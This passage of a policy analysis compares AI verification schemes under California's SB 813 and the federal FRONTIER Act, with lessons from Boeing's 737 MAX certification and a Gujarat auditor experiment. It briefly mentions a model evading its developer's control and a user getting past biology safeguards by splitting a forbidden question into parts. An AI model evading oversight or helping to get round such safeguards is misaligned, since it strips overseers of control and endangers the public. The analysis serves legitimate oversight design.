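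CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that California consider having officials assign verifiers to developers. A verifier would have much less reason to please the company it examined, but might have more reason to please the officials who assigned it work. Competition among verifiers would weaken because developers would no longer choose between them.

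These changes would bring California closer to Hadfield and Clark's original plan for state standards and compulsory verification. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. She was an obvious choice, but the state was taking advice on expanding the use of IVOs from one of the people who came up with the idea.

If the Legislature agreed, its hardest task would be to write standards specific enough that the IVOs did not set the failing score for the virus test themselves. The state would at least see the results, which SB 813 does not guarantee, but the public might not see them.

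The recommendations have no legal force. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Lawmakers could not introduce new bills until December 7, which would leave little more than two weeks for hearings and objections. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, so California has no designated verifiers yet.

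## The FRONTIER Act and federally licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire a verifier, whereas California's SB 813 lets developers ignore the verifiers the state recognises. Under the Act, the verifier would have a legal right to examine the developer's models, and its findings would go straight to the federal government. The bill would also stop states from imposing many rules of their own. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party.

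### From the June draft to the July bill

Seven weeks earlier the pair had released a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with jobs, research and cybersecurity. The draft would preempt some state laws for three years, meaning that federal law would displace them. That provision got most of the attention, as in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

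The July bill keeps only the draft's part about frontier models, and changes much of it. The table compares the draft, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes it, with the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
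| Who licenses verifiers | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Money for the overseer | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Registration fees only |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to halt a model | None | Yes |
| Employees who report violations | Reinstatement and double back pay if the company retaliates | No provision |
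| State laws displaced | Laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Developers' duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, with no end date |

The July bill is tougher on developers in an emergency and requires incidents to be reported sooner. But it gives the overseer less money and removes protection for employees who report a problem.

### Three tiers of developer

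The bill puts heavier duties on bigger companies, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. It measures money over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, and tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened.
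- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, register with the government, and pay an outside auditor each year to check whether it did what the framework promised.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety measures are good enough.

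The yearly auditor can find that a company kept all its promises even if those promises were weak. Only the IVO has to judge the promises themselves, and only top-tier companies need one.

Each of the upper tiers requires both revenue and spending, so a well-funded newcomer can avoid them. A laboratory that spent $20 billion before it sold anything would be an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The Under Secretary couldn't fix this by regulation because, as the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* observes, the bill allows the office-holder to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. That is a strange choice when better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

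### Weighing benefits against deaths

An IVO must decide whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of these things in the incident:

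- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an IVO examines the model from the virus example and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the model will help somebody start an outbreak that kills 200,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a year. The model's benefits outweigh that risk if it will also speed up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year, but not if it will save only 100.

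Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and better estimates wouldn't settle the matter, because the IVO also has to make several choices that are not technical. It must decide whether higher profits and cheaper software count as benefits and, if so, how many billions of dollars offset one death. It must decide whether a small chance of 200,000 deaths is worse than 200 certain deaths, and whether it matters that the people who might die are mostly not the people who will make money. It must also decide whether to compare the model with having no model at all or with a rival's model that is already on sale and nearly as good. The second comparison would make the benefits look much smaller.

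The bill leaves these questions open, so a private firm chosen by the developer will answer them first, and its answers will largely determine how much risk is acceptable.

Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable. Federal agencies do it constantly, and a rule that ignored benefits would forbid almost everything. But an agency that does it in a regulation has to explain its reasoning and take public comments. The bill's version also allows more risk as models become more useful. A model that might cure several cancers could pass with a risk that would be unacceptable in a chatbot, and the bill sets no maximum risk that applies regardless of benefits.

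An IVO can't block a release, either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to its developer, which has a strong incentive to release it. The bill's text supports this objection. A company's framework must explain how it decides whether to release a model, but the company needs nobody's approval. The IVO must report at least every six months, but its reports aren't tied to release dates, so a model could be in public use before the IVO has reported on it.

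### What the licence controls

The main public check on the IVO's value judgement comes earlier, when it applies for a licence. An applicant must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications, the subcontractors it will use, and how it will prescribe corrections and keep up with new technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation.

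The FRONTIER Act is more demanding than SB 813 on this point. If an applicant's plan set a failing score for the virus test, a federal official would have to approve that score and could be called to answer for it before Congress.

The finding still depends on the same undefined balance of benefits and risks. A plan doesn't have to explain how the applicant will count benefits, so the Under Secretary could license both a strict IVO and a permissive one, and developers could choose between them.

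The bill contains a better tool, an instruction to the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments by regulation. The Under Secretary could use that regulation to state which benefits count and what chance of mass death is too high in any circumstances. The public could then comment on the value judgement, and a court could check the reasons for it. The bill allows this but doesn't require it. If Congress doesn't want to choose the numbers itself, it could at least order the Under Secretary to do so in public.

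The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, or if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, loses its independence or lets its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to fail the benefit-risk test, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This exception gives an IVO a reason to put its criticisms in writing. The threat of revocation is weaker for engineered epidemics and other disasters that happen too rarely to expose a bad test.

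"Independence from the artificial intelligence industry" is a broader condition than independence from one client, but it will be hard to meet. Only a handful of very large developers must hire IVOs, and they will choose and presumably pay them. An IVO with two such clients would depend on the industry for most of its income, even if it owned no shares in AI companies. The bill bars the yearly auditors of large developers from taking payment that depends on the result, but it has no such ban for IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add one in the conflict-of-interest rules. If the government assigned IVOs, as California's advisers have suggested, the IVOs would at least not have to fear losing a client.

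The bill deals much better with access. METR had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Under the bill, a very large developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing. The developer could impose only narrow security conditions, and the IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on what it could examine.

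### A serious weakness, day by day

Suppose the company in the virus example is in the top tier. Its IVO discovers that a user can get past the model's biology safeguards by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process runs as follows:

1. On day 0 the IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously. The report describes the weakness and recommends corrections.
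2. By day 14 the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. By day 21 the IVO gives the company a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. By day 30 the company sends the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the IVO's findings and a redacted copy of the original assessment.
5. If the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general considers the redactions too broad, either can ask the Under Secretary to review them. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide, and can read the unredacted report to do so.

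Sending the report to the company and the government at the same time is valuable because the company can't keep bad news from the government while it negotiates. If an IVO learns something between regular reports that overturns an earlier conclusion, it must also send them both a supplemental report within seven days.

The process has no clear way to make the company fix the weakness. If the IVO's opinion on day 21 is that the company's plan won't work, the company must send that opinion to the Under Secretary, but this part of the bill doesn't expressly require it to do more. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check whether the company made the corrections. The civil penalties cover refusing access, missing a report and hiding or misstating findings, but not leaving the safeguards unchanged.

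Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The obvious tool would be a power to order specific corrections. Without it, the government has few options between asking for another report and shutting the model down, which it can do only if the danger is imminent.

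The public learns less than the government does. The company must publish the regular assessment, but not the IVO's later opinion or any supplemental report. People could therefore read that the IVO had found a weakness and never learn that it considered the repair inadequate. The company also makes the redactions, which it must describe and justify, but the permitted grounds include its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are most of what the assessment covers.

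### If the danger is imminent

If the IVO concludes that the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary then decides whether to act.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk loosely, as a "present or impending" one. Because a catastrophic risk is only a chance of disaster, a model that carries such a chance today arguably presents an "imminent" risk even if nobody expects an attack soon. The Secretary could therefore use the power against many frontier models or never use it, depending on how cautious they are.

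The Secretary can begin by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The order can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts no more than 45 days.

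The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A company that waited until day 10 might not get a decision until day 40, which would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapsed. A company that requested a hearing immediately would shorten the process, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision.

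At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. These are real protections, but the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, rules on the Secretary's own order.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding based on current facts for each renewal.

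A company can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order follows, unless it claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It could therefore lose up to 45 days of business before a judge looked at the evidence. If the provisional order lapsed without a final one, a court might never hear a non-constitutional challenge to it. After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the federal appeals court there, and both courts must move quickly. The order stays in force in the meantime unless a court suspends it, and the district court can overturn it only on ordinary administrative-law grounds, such as that it was arbitrary.

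In *Alpine*, the appeals court objected that a private body could expel a firm before any government review. That objection has little force here, because the IVO only refers the case and a public official decides it from the start. The delay before a court can act is still hard on the company, though it is easier to defend when a model might help start an epidemic than when a brokerage has overcharged its customers. Congress could reduce the unfairness by letting a judge review a provisional order within days while the order stays in force.

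Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates one can go to prison for up to ten years. The order normally extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape it by slightly changing the model and renaming it.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an order that was based on such a risk but didn't follow the procedure. Officials who have so far improvised would have to meet deadlines, give reasons and report to Congress, although the bill wouldn't stop them from restricting a model on other grounds.

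People outside the company get no comparable rights. A resident who believed the Secretary was ignoring a dangerous model could not demand an order or a hearing. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident confidentially. The Under Secretary "may" review their reports but must review those from developers.

### Safeguards the bill keeps

Several of the safeguards that people expect from a federal agency are in the text:

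- Every regulation has to go through notice and comment.
- Congress receives each emergency order within three days, a report on the use of that power twice a year and, from 2028, a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.
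- Officials can dispute a company's redactions.
- State attorneys general can opt in to receive reports, and can sue developers for penalties or a court order. If the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case has to wait.

The yearly GAO report, which has no equivalent in SB 813, is a particularly good idea because it would give Congress evidence on whether a market with so few buyers can support independent verifiers.

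Notice and comment may work less well than it should. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, on IVO licences and on which changes to a model count as substantial. The LessWrong post notes that the bill creates this official in a single line of its definitions, with no authorised budget or special power to hire experts, and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". The rest of the bill supports this prediction, since the only fees the Under Secretary can collect are meant to cover the cost of registering developers. Such an office might miss the deadline, copy whatever the industry suggested or claim good cause to skip the comment period.

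The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary. According to the post, the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Confirmation would let senators publicly question the candidate about industry ties and how much danger is acceptable. It would not protect the official from later dismissal, but the public would know something about the views of the person who approves the IVOs' methods.

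### Secrecy and immunity for verifiers

Section 5, the part of the bill on IVOs, exempts their assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from FOIA once the Under Secretary has them. FOIA already protects trade secrets, so the exemption's main effect is that only officials can dispute a redaction. Without the exemption, a journalist who thought an agency had withheld too much could sue, and a judge could order the agency to release more. The exemption probably also covers the IVO's opinion on the company's repairs, which the company doesn't have to publish. Congress could protect dangerous biological details without exempting the documents in full.

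The bill also shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed, except for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and they couldn't demand the IVO's internal documents until it had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules would not be liable as a matter of law.

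People therefore can't sue an IVO for ordinary carelessness. If an IVO forgot to run the virus test and an outbreak followed, the families could sue it only if they could show something close to deliberate wrongdoing. The exception doesn't cover property, so a business ruined by a cyberattack couldn't sue the IVO even for wilful misconduct.

There is a practical case for some protection, since a single epidemic could produce claims far larger than any testing firm could pay, and few firms would enter the market without a limit. Developers get no such protection, so victims could still sue the company that built the model, unlike under the original version of SB 813. But complete protection from negligence claims removes one of the few reasons an IVO has to resist pressure from a paying client. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance up to a fixed amount, would let firms enter the market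 while keeping them financially responsible for negligence.

### Preemption and the argument over it

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, decide what AI their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

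The sponsors read "new" as covering more than future laws, although the word could be read more narrowly. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the section targets. SB 813 might survive, since it doesn't require developers to do anything. But the section would almost certainly bar the compulsory verification that Newsom's advisers recommended in November.

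Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" and protect the public without undermining innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state ones, and stress that the heaviest duties fall only on the biggest companies. Fathom, the non-profit behind California's bill, praises the FRONTIER Act for building a competitive market of verifiers.

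The patchwork argument is stronger for some AI laws than for this one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses. That concern is sensible for laws on age checks or chatbots, but a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations can also afford lawyers to interpret three state statutes. CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

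ARI objects that the preemption in section 9 of the July bill has no end date, so it would last until Congress repealed it. Commenting on the June draft's three-year limit, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against that draft, warning that the technology industry would use such a clause in court to attack state laws.

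Another problem is that Section 9 has no delayed start, so states could lose their laws on the day the bill was enacted, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable IVO licence to hire an IVO, which would then have up to six months to report. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the first assessment might be two years away. Even a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another critical post, calls it a bold bet to displace named state laws when the federal version "might not survive review".

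The ban on state rules also covers more than the bill's own duties do. For example, a frontier developer that had spent $900 million on AI would not need an outside auditor under the FRONTIER Act, and no state could require it to hire one.

The bill also drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an employee could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, but would have no protection under the bill if the company found out and fired them. Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored an IVO's advice, so restoring the June language would make the rest of the bill work better.

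### The November revisions

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which changed Trahan's bargaining position. On November 19 she released an outline of a revised bill. Its best-documented change is "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This would answer most of the complaints about section 9, because a state could require an audit even if Congress had not.

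Courts would still have to decide which law is more protective, which can be hard. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, which died in Utah's Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". The bill gave developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but it also gave whistleblowers a right to sue, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. A judge who compared the two provision by provision would keep Utah's whistleblower rule and discard its deadline, while one who compared them as a whole might keep or discard the entire Utah law. Congress should specify the provision-by-provision method, since it would preserve the stronger rule on each point.

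*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also broaden the rules on reporting incidents. Companies would face new disclosure and audit requirements when they use AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The July bill covers catastrophic risks from companies' internal use of their models, but it doesn't specifically require companies to disclose how much of their research those models are doing.

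Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. By late November there was still no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Industry positions and prospects

OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. In July, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that supported it, and CCIA was not among them. A September paper co-written by Bogen at CDT warns that outside assessment schemes could lead to capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the industry, and to "regulatory moats" that protect established companies from new rivals. It adds that industry proposals mostly target catastrophes and may miss harm to civil rights.

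Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would also require outside evaluators to review developers and report imminent dangers within 72 hours, and it would override some state laws. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it protects whistleblowers. The biggest difference is in emergencies, when the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. Developers would get an independent decision before they lost any business, but a dangerous model would stay available while the department argued its case. Anthropic would be subject to the law and has already been the target of federal restrictions, so it has reason to prefer that a judge decide.

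H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, so Trahan will probably have to introduce her revised version as a new bill. That bill would compete with other proposals, including an outline for a SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats, enough to pass a bill there without Republican votes. In the Senate they will have 56 votes, four fewer than the 60 normally needed to end debate, and neither majority is close to the two-thirds required to override a veto. President Trump's administration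 has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws, so the change that makes Trahan's bill more acceptable to its critics may also make him less likely to sign it.

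## What delegated checking did in aviation, medical devices and factory pollution

California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on private checkers to report honestly on the companies that choose them. No checker has yet worked under either, so evidence of how such checkers behave must come from older industries. For decades, aircraft makers, factories and makers of medical implants have employed or paid some of the people who check their safety.

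### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American aircraft design before anyone can sell or use it in the United States. The law lets the agency delegate part of this work to qualified outsiders, including the manufacturer's own staff. During the 737 MAX's certification, these people were called authorised representatives. Boeing employed them, but they acted on the FAA's behalf when they checked a system against the agency's requirements.

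The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years because it has limited staff and a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Aviation regulators in other countries also delegate. In 2005 the FAA set up its present programme, which gives authority to a company as a whole and lets a unit inside the company do the work. The FAA intended to delegate the checking of low-risk, well-understood designs and stay directly involved with new or safety-critical ones, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which is based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff.

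This division works only if somebody tells the FAA that a design is new. On the 737 MAX, Boeing could save money by describing a new system as part of an old one.

### What the FAA did not learn about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. The committee's staff reconstructed what Boeing employees, including the representatives, knew about it:

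- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
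- In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design.
- In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.
- Also in 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and acting on faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA.

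The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS, which forced the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed. Much the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

Boeing's representatives found the faults that later caused both crashes, but raised them only with Boeing, their employer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that not all of these failures to tell the FAA broke its rules, and that in several cases the representatives had no duty to pass the information on. They also had reasons to keep quiet. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

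Some of the blame belongs to the FAA. Its managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing on a rudder cable in the MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's certification staff, 56% thought outside influence on the FAA was too strong and was affecting safety. Ending the delegation would not have been enough, because the officials who took over the work would have answered to the same managers.

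The committee's staff worked for one party, but the Transportation Department's inspector general also found serious weaknesses. His auditors concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, as AVweb reported, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This is more worrying than a finding that Boeing broke the rules, because stricter enforcement of the same rules might not have prevented the crashes.

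### The 2020 reforms and their results

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act with support from both parties. It kept the delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a company selects as a representative.
- Companies face fines if their managers interfere with the representatives' work.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about new and safety-critical systems, including software that can act on the controls without a pilot's command.
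- The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings that depend on them.
- Manufacturers' employees who report safety violations have legal protection against retaliation.

Two months later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that it was "not clear" whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations. It was still short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

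An expert panel required by the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through decisions about pay and furloughs. This danger will be hard to remove completely as long as Boeing employs the representatives.

The FAA has also changed who signs off each finished plane, which is a separate job from approving the design. It took that power away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault unrelated to MCAS. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years, and that September it began letting Boeing issue certificates for some new planes again, in alternate weeks with the agency. Alternating weeks saves the FAA time and gives it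 its own findings to compare with Boeing's.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the internal team that each company promised to create under the White House accord. Like Boeing's representatives, the team's members will work for the company whose controls they check, but they will have no legal duty to report to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would report directly to the government, but the July bill lacks the employee protection that Congress thought necessary in aviation.

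The way Boeing presented MCAS suggests that an AI developer could avoid a fresh assessment by describing a far more capable model as a small update to an old one. The FRONTIER Act leaves the definition of a substantial change to regulations, and the industry will have good reason to argue for a narrow one.

But aviation regulators have evidence that AI regulators lack. They count accidents, and investigators can usually work out what caused one. Two crashes of the new MAX within five months made the failure clear, and regulators around the world had grounded the plane within days of the second. Even before the crashes, the simulator result could be judged against an accepted figure of four seconds. The virus test has no such figure, and investigators might never trace an outbreak back to an AI model.

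### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

Boeing's case shows how a conflict of interest can contribute to a disaster, but a single case cannot show how much difference removing the conflict would make. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured that difference in a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

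Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and renew their certification every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

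The safeguards didn't work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for audits by private firms. They randomly put 233 of them under the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

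1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factory had to accept its auditor.
2. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen, but not where or when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers scored auditors by the average gap between their readings and the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

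Near the end of the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. For soot and other airborne particles, the ordinary auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

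The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors' readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have. A survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories accounted for the drop, most of which was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was below one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but factories slightly over the limit faced only a weak threat.

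### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues randomised the whole package, so they can credit it with the more honest reports and the cleaner factories. They cannot say how much random assignment of auditors, central payment or repeat readings would have achieved alone, because every factory under the new rules got all three. They think the parts depend on each other. For instance, higher pay without repeat readings would let an auditor keep the extra money and go on inventing figures.

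Accuracy pay began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. As soon as it started, auditors under the new rules reported markedly higher pollution, while those under the old rules did not. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

Some audit firms in the experiment worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms reported more violations at the factories that had not chosen them. This rules out the explanation that the new system attracted more honest firms. It is the most useful result for designing a verification scheme, because it suggests that screening verifiers for good character and qualifications will achieve little if their clients can still replace them.

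There is similar evidence from finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

Like the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, SB 813's ban on payments that depend on an audit's result leaves the developer free to change verifiers. Having the government assign verifiers, an option California's advisers raised in November, would remove that freedom, but the Gujarat experiment provides no evidence that assignment alone would be enough.

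The repeat readings used to check factory pollution would be hard to copy for AI models. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar results, and the law sets a maximum concentration. An AI model's result depends on how the tester words the questions, what tools the model can use and how long the tester keeps trying. A worse result from a second laboratory could therefore mean that the first one cheated or only that the second one tried harder.

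A simpler version would still be useful. A government laboratory could rerun a random sample of questions from a verifier's virus test on the same model with the same settings. This would catch a verifier that invented results or skipped questions, as many auditors in Gujarat apparently did, but not one that honestly ran a test too easy to reveal the danger.

Random assignment was simple in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, but a handful of AI developers may have only two or three qualified verifiers between them. The researchers suggest that concerns about reputation may keep auditors more honest in a market with few firms, but add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They followed the new system for only two years, and warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

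Honest reports also changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. Unless the danger is imminent, the FRONTIER Act has no comparable threat for a developer that leaves weak safeguards unchanged. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that better reports alone would make models safer.

### A fraud that the certifier missed

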